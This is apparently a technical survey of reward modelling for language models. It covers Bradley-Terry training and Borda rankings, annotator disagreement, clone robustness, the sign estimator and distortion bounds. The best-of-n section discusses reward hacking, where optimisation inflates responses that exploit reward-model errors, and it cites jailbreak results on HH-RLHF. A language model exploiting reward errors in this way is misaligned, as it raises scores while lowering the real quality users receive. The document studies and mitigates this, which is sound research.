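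As a simplified example, suppose a reward model's score is length + 0.5 × confidence, with both features normally distributed in the starting model's responses and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. KL-regularised training with β = 1 then raises average confidence by 0.5 plus the correlation between the two features. If the developer removes length from the score, confidence rises by 0.5 regardless of the correlation.

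| Correlation between length and confidence | Rise in confidence before the correction | Rise in confidence after it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the preference for length had been keeping confidence down, so the correction lets confidence rise. In the second row, the same correction reduces overconfidence. The reward model is the same in both rows, so the developer could not predict which will happen from any test of the reward model on a fixed set of responses.

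Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They construct four starting models for which the reward model, the correction and every benchmark result are identical. The correction succeeds for the first model, helps the second but shifts a different bias, shifts a bias in the third without improving quality, and lowers quality in the fourth. The outcomes differ even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every test response.

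Researchers can tell the four cases apart by testing the language model's responses after optimisation, provided that they measure both quality and the other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with two or more starting models. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to show that it had removed one bias without shifting another. Their test can't detect a shift to a feature that nobody measured. Confidence rose only slightly in their experiment, so it may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

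A published length correction, re-examined on five reward models, cut the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the corrected models favoured shorter responses, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

### When is best-of-n safe?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a guarantee that depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, meaning how often the starting model writes good responses. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the starting model's responses. To measure coverage, pick a good target model and define

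C = average over the target's responses of (target probability / starting probability)

If the target always writes one excellent response that the starting model writes 5% of the time, C is 1/0.05 = 20. A larger C means worse coverage. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and n large enough relative to C, the shortfall from the target's quality is at most about

C × log(1/ε) / n + ε × √n

The first term shrinks as n grows because the samples are more likely to include a good response. The second grows because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as likely as before. The average squared error can therefore rise from ε² to n × ε², so the average error can be as high as ε × √n. If ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.04 for n = 16 and 1 for n = 10,000, where the guarantee is useless.

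So best-of-n is safe if good responses are common enough for a modest n to find them and the errors are small compared with 1/√n. The guarantee is stronger under uniform coverage, which limits how many times as likely any response can be under the target as under the starting model. If that limit is 20 and ε is 0.01, n should be around 20 × log(100) ≈ 92, and the shortfall is on the order of 0.1. Without uniform coverage, the best possible bound on best-of-n's shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), even with the ideal n.

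These are worst-case results, and many reward models will do better. The conditions are hard to check because developers don't know the true quality of every response. A reward model's accuracy on responses from other language models doesn't establish a small ε, because ε refers to the starting model's own responses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a more practical method, which tunes n to stop before quality declines.

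Huang and colleagues propose replacing best-of-n with a rule that reacts less to extreme scores:

new probability = starting probability × max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows in proportion to the score above λ, whereas in KL-regularised training it grows exponentially. In the earlier example with one exploit per 1,000 responses, KL-regularised training with β = 1 would raise the exploit's share to 89%. The new rule with β = 1 would raise it to 1.1%. The cost is a smaller gain on the other responses, whose average quality would be 0.7 instead of 1. The log-sigmoid-centred transformation also limits the benefit of extreme scores.

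With β fixed, the new rule's quality guarantee holds however many samples are drawn. In a test on school mathematics problems with a general-purpose reward model, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new rule's accuracy did not decline.

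## What ranking does training produce when annotators disagree?

When annotators want different things, Bradley-Terry training with ideal data ranks responses by Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. So the order of two responses can depend on which other responses the annotators saw.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers which responses they find more helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the reward model gives responses about the grant lower scores, and training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, while low-income students lose information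 they need to pay for college.

Suppose 80% of annotators are high-income students who prefer a response that leaves out a grant, and the other 20% are low-income students who prefer one that mentions it. Income affects their choices, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information hidden context. Bradley-Terry training scores the response without the grant log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points higher. This correctly predicts that 80% of annotators will choose it, but the ranking is wrong for every low-income student.

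Hidden context can also come from the annotators' instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on ordinary helpfulness comparisons and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

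| Training data | Harmful response scored higher on jailbreak prompts | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Each annotator knew which instructions applied, but the combined data didn't include those instructions as an input. The model trained on both parts of the data still favoured the harmful response on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, because a full answer looks more helpful than a refusal.

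### Why training ranks responses by Borda score

Take one prompt and a fixed set of responses. Suppose annotators compare every pair equally often, the data are unlimited, and the reward model can give each response any score. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and let σ be the logistic function. The average loss on this pair is

−P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y))

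Raising r(y) slightly changes this loss at the rate

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)

which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, these rates must add up to zero for each response y:

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of P(y, z)

Here z runs over all the other responses. The right-hand side is y's Borda sum, and dividing it by the number of other responses gives y's Borda score. So training matches the total wins the reward model predicts for each response to the actual total, but it doesn't have to match the share of wins for each pair.

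To compare two responses, add 1/2 to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself. Since σ(0) = 1/2, the left-hand side becomes f(r(y)), where

f(t) = sum over all responses z, including y, of σ(t − r(z))

The function f is the same for every response, and it increases with t because the logistic function does. One response therefore has a higher score than another if and only if it has a higher Borda sum.

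The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum. If one response wins every comparison, there is no minimum, because the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises. A small penalty on large scores restores the minimum and adds λr(y) to the left-hand side, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The left-hand side still increases with the score, so the ranking still follows the Borda sums. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

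Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a small simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at their number. Options from 0.8 up were worth twice their number in half of the comparisons and nothing in the rest. Each option's average value therefore equalled its number, but the learned scores closely followed the Borda score, which is about 0.9 for options just below 0.8 and only 0.45 to 0.55 for those from 0.8 up.

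Ranking by Borda score favours responses that most people find acceptable. Suppose 55% of annotators rank x first among ten responses and 45% rank it last. The 55% rank another response, m, second, and the 45% rank it first. On average, x beats 55% of its rivals and m beats 94%, so m gets the higher score even though a majority prefers x. This may be a sensible compromise, but Halpern and colleagues mention the classic objection that Borda can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

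### How another response can reverse the order

Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, and two others rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. If the developer collects comparisons only between *a* and *b*, then *a* wins 60% of them, and training scores it 0.41 points above *b*. If annotators compare all three responses, *a* wins 60% of its comparisons with *b* and 60% with *c*, while *b* wins all of its comparisons with *c*.

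| Response | Preferred to a | Preferred to b | Preferred to c | Borda sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| b | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Now b ranks first, although nobody changed their mind and three of the five annotators prefer a to b. Everyone prefers b to c, which gives b enough extra wins to overtake a. Solving the equations puts b 0.31 points above a and c 1.24 points below a. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators prefer b to a, when 40% do.

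Best-of-n would return b whenever the samples included it. KL-regularised training can turn the small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour. If the starting model writes a and b equally often and β = 0.1, training on the scores from all three comparisons makes the model write b about 21 times as often as a, while training on the scores from the two-way comparison makes it write a about 58 times as often as b.

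The ranking also depends on how often annotators see c. If the developer draws both responses in each comparison at random, b overtakes a once c makes up more than 20% of the draws. The responses usually come from a language model, so switching to another model could reverse the order of a and b just because the new model produces c more often. Collecting more comparisons from the same model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the ranking would stay the same.

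Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this example by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name its favourite colour. Blue stood for a, red for b and green for c. The researchers simulated 2,048 choices by annotators with the preferences above, trained a reward model on them, and then trained the language model against its scores. With only red and blue available, the model almost always answered blue. With green added, it almost always answered red. The experiment confirms that the theorem holds in actual training, but because it has only one prompt and three one-word responses, it provides little evidence of how often such reversals happen with ordinary chatbot responses.

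Because the ranking depends on other responses, annotators also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who like a best claimed to prefer c to b, the Borda sum of b would fall to 0.8 and that of c would rise to 1.0, so their favourite would win with 1.2.

### Near-copies

In the example, c could be a near-copy of b, such as the same answer with a typo. Everyone prefers b to c, and annotators who prefer a to b also prefer a to c. Adding c makes b win.

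Voting theorists call such candidates clones. Under Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 definition, a group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone can't change which candidate wins, except by replacing one winning clone with another. The Borda rule fails this test. This failure matters more for language models than for most elections, because a language model can easily write twenty versions of one answer and two of another.

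Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding an exact copy of one option can reverse the ranking of two others. In their example, 64% of the population prefer a to b, 45% prefer a to c, and 64% prefer b to c. Adding an exact copy of c reverses the ranking of a and b.

| Response | Borda sum before | Borda sum with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.09 | 1.54 |
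| b | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| c | 0.91 | 1.41 |

The response b does better against c than a does, and the copy makes that advantage count twice.

Developers can merge exact copies before training, but language models rarely repeat a long response word for word. Procaccia and colleagues therefore define a condition for near-copies, using a measure of the distance between responses. One possible measure is the distance between the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent each text. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response y′ within ε of an existing response y always gives

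|new score of y − new score of y′| ≤ δ

|new score of z − old score of z| ≤ δ, for every response z in the original set

When a near-copy of a response is added, the original and the copy must get almost the same score, and the scores of the existing responses must barely change. This condition applies only when the data match the true preference shares for every pair, since extra comparisons would otherwise add useful information. Bradley-Terry training fails it, because adding an exact copy of response c still changes the scores.

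### Weighting the comparisons

To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses that resemble others. The weight w(y) is the share of the space of all possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. For example, if the space is a unit square with responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy gets 0.395 and the original gets 0.025, for a total of 0.42, slightly more than the original's earlier 0.375.

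The new loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses and includes a penalty on large scores:

−sum over y, z of w(y) w(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) × sum over y of w(y) r(y)²

If the responses are spread evenly, the weights are equal and the weighted loss is the ordinary loss up to scale. Otherwise, the scores follow a weighted Borda score, which is a response's chance of beating an opponent drawn according to the weights. In the example with the exact copy, suppose a and b each have weight 1/3, and c and its copy share the remaining third. The weighted scores of a and b are then 0.53 and 0.50 with or without the copy, so a stays first.

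Procaccia and colleagues prove that training with this loss is robust to approximate clones, provided that each annotator's opinion changes gradually with distance, which makes choices between sufficiently close responses almost random. The five annotators in the earlier example violate this assumption because they all prefer b to c. With weights of 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c, b still beats a by 0.575 to 0.55.

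Annotators can strongly prefer one of two similar texts. "Take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" are nearly the same sentence, but a doctor would not choose between them at random. If the embedding puts them close together, the method would treat them as copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that the weights depend on the embedding, the distance measure and the space of possible responses, all of which the developer has to choose. An odd response can also get a large weight just because it has no neighbours.

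Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted loss on responses to a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, descriptions about romance had the highest average score on the original data, but those about art did after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted loss gave each topic roughly the same average score in both cases. The researchers caution that language models may not normally write descriptions that fall so neatly into topics, and that they don't know how common harmful near-copies are in practice.

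### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The example with five annotators violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a condition from voting theory. IIA requires that the collective order of a and b depend only on how each person ranks a against b, regardless of their opinions about c.

Researchers who study individual choices use the same name for a condition on probabilities. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, state it as follows: the ratio between the chances of choosing two options must stay the same whatever other options are available. The Bradley-Terry model has this property built in. For a choice among several responses, its standard extension is

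P(y chosen) = e^r(y) / (sum of e^r(z) over the available responses z)

The ratio of the chances for y and y′ is e^(r(y) − r(y′)), which doesn't involve any other response.

Mixed populations don't follow IIA. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a chatbot guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of the people like dogs and half like cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get 50% of the choices. When "feline" is added as a third option, dog lovers still choose "dog", while cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline". "Dog" keeps its 50% and the other two get 25% each, so the ratio of "dog" to "cat" rises from 1 to 2. A model with IIA that gives all three words the same score would predict a third each.

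Pairwise comparisons can also violate the condition on probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of preferring a to c must equal the odds of preferring a to b times the odds of preferring b to c. Among the five annotators, the odds of preferring a to b are 3 to 2 and everyone prefers b to c, so the odds of preferring a to c should be infinite, but they are also 3 to 2.

This explains why the learned ranking violates the voting version of IIA. If the population followed the Bradley-Terry model, training would fit every share exactly, and the gap between the scores of a and b would equal the log odds that an annotator prefers a to b, whatever else the annotators compared. In a mixed population, there may be no set of scores that fits all the shares, so training finds a compromise, which can change when another response is added. In principle, a developer could look for this problem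 by checking whether the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. That requires many labels for each pair among at least three responses, and most datasets have one label per pair.

The built-in assumption causes worse errors when annotators choose from more than two responses. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. They then used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, telling it to pick the more informative answer 70% of the time and the more concise one 30%. They trained a small reward model on 800 choices between one answer from each model, and it almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher, as the majority would want.

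They then trained another reward model on 800 choices among four answers, three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. Annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but the new reward model usually gave GPT-3.5's answers higher scores, and its accuracy on pairs fell below 50%. The three GPT-4 answers split their 70% of the choices, getting about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. Fitting these shares gives the GPT-3.5 answer a score log(0.30/0.233) = 0.25 points higher than each GPT-4 answer.

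Xu and colleagues consider the flaw mild in the usual setup with two responses. But longer lists are common where a chatbot suggests messages for a customer service agent to pick from. A developer can avoid the division of votes by asking annotators to rank the whole list and then splitting each ranking into pairs. The resulting scores still follow the Borda rule, so they depend on which responses were on the list.

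### Replacing labels with the majority vote

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating disagreement as noise. Each share P(y, z) then becomes 1 if most annotators prefer y and 0 if most prefer z. The proof above still works, with the small penalty on large scores, but the Borda sum is now the number of majority contests that y wins. Training therefore implements Copeland's rule, which ranks by this number.

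Among the five annotators, a beats both b and c by 3 votes to 2, and b beats c. The win counts for a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0, so a ranks first, as it did without c.

Majority labels have the drawback of counting a 51% majority as much as a 99% majority. In the college example, the grant response would lose under either rule, but individual labels limit the gap to 1.39 points, while with majority labels only the penalty limits it. KL-regularised training would then suppress information about the grant much more strongly.

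Having one annotator label each pair also produces shares of 0 and 1, but the effect is different. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that training agrees with pairwise majorities when each comparison has a single evaluator. "Majority" here can only mean the majority of the labels collected, which is one person's choice. If a randomly chosen member of the five labels each pair, a wins both its contests 36% of the time and b wins both of its 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, each response wins once, so they tie. On average, a wins 1.2 contests and b wins 1.4, the same as their Borda sums.

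In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) propose a loss meant to approximate Copeland's rule using individual labels, so developers wouldn't need several labels for each pair. A large score gap can reduce this loss by only a limited amount. They prove that, for any single pair, the score gap that minimises the loss favours the majority's choice. The Bradley-Terry loss also has this property, as they note, so the proof doesn't settle how the new loss ranks three or more responses.

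Copeland's rule also violates IIA. In a population constructed by Procaccia and colleagues, majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. With only a and b, a wins. When c is added, each response wins one contest, so all three tie. When an exact copy of c is added too, b wins two contests and a still wins one, so b ranks above a.

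## When does a different mix of annotators reverse the ranking?

A reward model trained on a mixed population ranks responses by Borda score, which averages over annotators. Changing the mix of annotators can therefore change the ranking, even if they judge the same responses and nobody's preferences change.

### The tipping share

Suppose group g makes a share s_g of the comparisons, and let B_g(y) be the Borda score of response y within that group. If every group judges the same pairs equally often, the pool's Borda score is the share-weighted average of the groups' scores:

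B(y) = sum over g of s_g × B_g(y)

For two responses y and z, let D_g = B_g(y) − B_g(z), which is positive if group g ranks y higher. Then

B(y) − B(z) = sum over g of s_g × D_g

Ignoring ties, two responses keep their order under every mix of annotators if and only if all groups agree on that order. If D_g is positive in every group, the sum is positive whatever the shares are. If one group ranks y higher and another ranks z higher, the order reverses between a pool drawn entirely from the first group and one drawn entirely from the second.

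When two groups disagree, the order flips at a particular share of group 1:

tipping share = |D₂| / (|D₁| + |D₂|)

Suppose group 1 prefers y to z 80% of the time and group 2 only 30%. With only two responses, these percentages are y's Borda scores, so D₁ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and D₂ = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The tipping share is 0.4/1.0 = 40%.

| Share of group 1 | Comparisons that y wins | Score of y minus score of z |
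|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 |

If group 1 makes up 60% of the annotators but 30% of the users, the reward model ranks y first even though most users prefer z. KL-regularised training would magnify this mismatch, just as it magnified the small score gap among the five annotators.

A shift in the annotator mix reverses the ranking only if it crosses the tipping share, however large the shift is. In this example, going from 90% to 45% of group 1 leaves the order unchanged, while going from 42% to 38% reverses it. The tipping share depends on how lopsided each group's preferences are. If group 1 preferred y 95% of the time and group 2 preferred it 45% of the time, y would stay ahead until group 1 fell below 10%.

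With three or more responses, each pair has its own tipping share, the share of annotators from one group at which the pair's order reverses. Suppose group 1 always prefers x and m to w, and prefers x to m 80% of the time, while group 2 always prefers w and m to x, and prefers w to m 80% of the time.

| Share of group 1 | Borda score of x | Borda score of m | Borda score of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.675 | 0.600 | 0.225 |
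| 50% | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
| 25% | 0.225 | 0.600 | 0.675 |

The compromise m ranks first whenever group 1's share is between one third and two thirds, although each group prefers its own favourite to m by 80 to 20.

### What the calculation assumes

The assumption most likely to fail is that all groups judge the same pairs. Suppose annotators never compare y with z directly, but compare each with a third response, c.

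| | y beats c | z beats c |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Group 2 | 30% | 20% |

Both groups rank y above z. But if group 1 makes only 10% of the comparisons that involve y and 90% of those that involve z, then y beats c 36% of the time overall and z beats it 74% of the time. Training then scores z 1.6 points above y, which reverses both groups' ranking. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It could happen if a developer sends a new language model's responses to a newly hired team of annotators.

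The shares also count comparisons, not people, so a few full-time annotators can outweigh a much larger group of occasional ones. The derivation assumes that users in a group have the same preferences as the annotators who represent it, which may not be true of paid annotators. It also lets the reward model give each response any score, but a real reward model scores similar responses similarly, so its ranking may reverse at a somewhat different share.

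A developer who knows each annotator's group and the mix of groups among users can correct for the mismatch by weighting the comparisons. In the example with y and z, each comparison from group 1 gets a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and each one from group 2 gets a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The weighted share that prefers y is then 45%, the same as among users.

### Why strength of preference gets lost

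Borda scores count how many people prefer a response, and matching the mix of users doesn't reveal how much each person cares. Suppose each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, meaning the values they place on the responses. For 70% of people, y is worth 1 point more than z, and for the other 30% it is worth 3 points less. The 70% choose y 73% of the time, and the 30% choose it 5% of the time. Overall, y wins

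0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

or about 53% of comparisons, so training ranks it first. But the average utility of y is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 relative to z, so people are worse off with y on average.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses populations like this to show that the loss can be arbitrarily large. Each person casts one vote per comparison, and someone who would lose 3 points already votes against y 95% of the time, so their vote can hardly change if they would lose 100 points instead. The table shows what share of people must gain 1 point from y for y to rank first.

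| Loss for everyone else | Share needed under training | Share needed for higher average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 66% | 75% |
| 10 | 68% | 91% |
| 100 | 68% | 99% |

With a loss of 100 and 70% of people gaining 1, y has an average utility of −29.3, and training still ranks it first.

A ranking by average utility also has a tipping share, because a pool's average utility is the average of its groups' average utilities, weighted by each group's share. Even a perfect measure of average utility would therefore not make the ranking stable across pools. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as a choice the developer has to make, and shows how to maximise weighted average utility while limiting how much any individual or group may lose.

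The case for averaging utilities goes back to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individual and collective choices between gambles both satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Applying this to comparisons also assumes that everyone's utilities are on the same scale. In the individual Bradley-Terry model, a person who chooses more consistently counts as caring more. Whitfill and Slocum dispute this link.

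### Firm preferences get less weight

Aouad and colleagues also work out how much influence each person has. They assume that utilities are linear, which means that each response has a list of numerical features, each person has a weight for every feature, and the utility is the weighted sum. If the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0, the learned weights are proportional to

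average over people of (influence × the person's weights)

where a person's influence is the average, over all pairs, of p(1 − p), and p is the chance that the person prefers one particular response of the pair. This is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and close to 0 for someone who is nearly certain. If influence were the same for everyone, training would recover the average weights.

For a single feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives these values.

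| Weight that a person puts on the feature | Influence | Influence × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

Someone who cares 100 times as much as another person moves the result only about twice as far. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, a person's total effect levels off at about 0.40 as their preferences get firmer and doesn't fall to zero, although they write that training ignores the people with the firmest preferences in the limit.

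One of their examples shows how this can produce a wrong ranking. Suppose the two features are detail and humour. Half of the people give detail a weight of 2 and humour a weight of −1, and the other half give them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 for detail and 0 for humour, so humour shouldn't affect the ranking. But the people who dislike humour have firmer preferences overall, so their influence is 0.141, compared with 0.207 for the people who like it. The learned weights are proportional to

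0.141 × (2, −1) + 0.207 × (0, 1) = (0.28, 0.07)

Humour now counts for 23% as much as detail. If a response is one unit funnier than another but 0.1 units less detailed, the reward model ranks the funnier one higher, although its average utility is lower and only 48% of people prefer it.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues' remedy is to change the loss. The usual loss rewards the model for predicting the right percentages, while their sign estimator only tries to put the chosen response ahead:

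loss = −average of (+1 if the model ranks the chosen response higher, −1 if it ranks it lower)

Minimising this loss is the same as maximising pair accuracy on the training data. In the humour example, 52% of people choose the more detailed response, so the sign estimator ranks it first.

The method ranks responses correctly by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric. For example, for every person whose utility gap between two responses is 2 points above the average gap, there must be another whose gap is 2 points below it.

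1. Let t be the average gap between responses y and z, and let ε be a person's deviation from it. The share of people who prefer y is g(t), the average of σ(t + ε) over everyone, which increases with t.
2. If t = 0, every person with deviation ε has a counterpart with deviation −ε. Since σ(ε) + σ(−ε) = 1, their choices average 1/2, so g(0) = 1/2.
3. Therefore more than half of people prefer y exactly when t is positive, and a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair also follows average utility.

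For example, if half the annotators have a gap of 2.5 and half have a gap of −1.5, the average gap is 0.5 and y wins (0.924 + 0.182)/2 ≈ 55% of comparisons.

This result depends entirely on symmetry. The population in which 70% gain 1 point and 30% lose 3 is not symmetric, and the sign estimator ranks y first there too, because y wins 53% of comparisons. The estimator assumes that strong preferences on the two sides cancel out instead of measuring their strength, and it removes the extra error that comes from fitting percentages. Symmetry holds for the normal distributions that economists usually use to model differences in taste, but it seems less plausible where a response is mildly useful to most people and harmful to a few, as in the college grant example.

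A tiny change in the scores usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the loss has no slope that training could follow. Aouad and colleagues replace the jump from −1 to +1 with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, if utilities are linear and some technical conditions hold. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data. Earlier general methods for mixed populations slow down sharply as the number of features grows.

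The researchers tested the method on 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, using 200 "digital twins", each a simulated person based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini played each twin and gave the probability that the twin would prefer one response to the other. The researchers fitted 2,880 feature weights to each twin and treated the average across the 200 twins as the true weights that the method should recover. They then measured the angle between the learned and true average weights, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means they are unrelated, and counted the response pairs that the two sets of weights ranked differently.

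| | Usual training | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently | 12% | 8% |
| Pairs ranked differently, with differences between twins scaled up 12 times | 18% | 11% |

The twins' preferences did not have to be symmetric, so the method tolerates some asymmetry. It also beat an approach that sorts annotators into two, three or five types and fits a reward model to each, even though that approach needs data on which comparisons came from the same person. However, an angle of 41° is still large, and the ground truth was itself a linear model fitted to one language model's simulations of 200 people. A later version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports better predictions on real human feedback, but real data don't record average utility, so this test can show only that the method predicts choices better.

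### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Without an assumption like symmetry, no method can recover average utility from one comparison per person, no matter how many people take part. An example is three populations choosing between y and z.

| Population | Comparisons that y wins | Average utility of y relative to z |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| 66.2% gain 1 from y and 33.8% lose 3 | 50% | −0.35 |
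| 66.2% lose 1 from y and 33.8% gain 3 | 50% | +0.35 |

If each person answers once, the data from all three populations look like a series of fair coin flips, so the developer can't tell from them which population they have. But the right choice depends on the population: it is z if a minority loses 3 points and y if a minority gains 3.

Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the curve that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities. If it were a straight line, people's average choice probability would determine their average utility gap. With any other curve, two populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities.

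### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a training method's distortion as the highest average utility a language model could achieve divided by the average utility the trained model achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means the method may achieve only half the possible average utility.

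The definition needs a limited scale, so every utility is between 0 and 1, and a number k sets how reliably people choose the response they value more:

P(a person prefers y to z) = σ(k × (utility of y − utility of z))

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

For large k this is about k/2. The proof constructs a population in which every pair of responses is tied. With k = 5, for example, suppose 2.5% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The few people who care a lot balance the many who care a little, so each response wins half of its comparisons. But a's average utility is about 0.025, while each of the others averages about 0.01. If there are many responses, a method that can't tell them apart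 will almost never pick a, so it gets only about 40% of the possible utility.

Without a KL penalty, ordinary training picks the response with the highest Borda score. This method's distortion is at most the square of the lower bound, and at least about k when k is large.

| k | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee any method can give | Upper limit for ordinary training |
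|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees are better when people choose less reliably. If k is small, the logistic curve is almost straight over the range of possible gaps, so win rates nearly reveal average utility. But the differences in win rates are also smaller, so detecting them takes many more comparisons. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, study the opposite case, in which people rank responses without errors and their rankings reveal only the order of their preferences, not the strength. Without further assumptions, no rule that always picks a single winner can guarantee anything in this case. If utilities are linear in d non-negative features that add up to 1 for each person and each response, the best randomised rule has a distortion on the order of √d, however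 many responses there are.

When the comparisons don't match the starting model, limiting how far the language model may move from that model can make ordinary training much worse. Gölz and colleagues show that the training's distortion can then grow exponentially with k. The following example uses their construction with k = 10.

| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 in 1,000 people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
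| 1 in 1,000 people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose almost all comparisons in the training data involve c, which appears 2,000 times as often as a or b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b beats it slightly more often (0.10% against 0.06%) because of the one person in 1,000 who wants b. Training therefore scores b above a. This matters if the language model starts out writing a and b about equally often and practically never writes c. Training then pushes it towards b, whose average utility is 0.001, and away from a, whose average utility is 0.1.

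*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the distortion to the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model's own responses, not to ordinary training itself. They analyse a version of training that limits how extreme the scores can be. For a representative range of KL penalties, its distortion is on the order of k × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. B limits the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. If the two frequencies match, the distortion is on the order of k, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. Because B is a logarithm, a response that is 100 times as common in the comparisons as in the model's own writing requires a B of only about 4.6. The paper's summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the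 mismatch is extreme.

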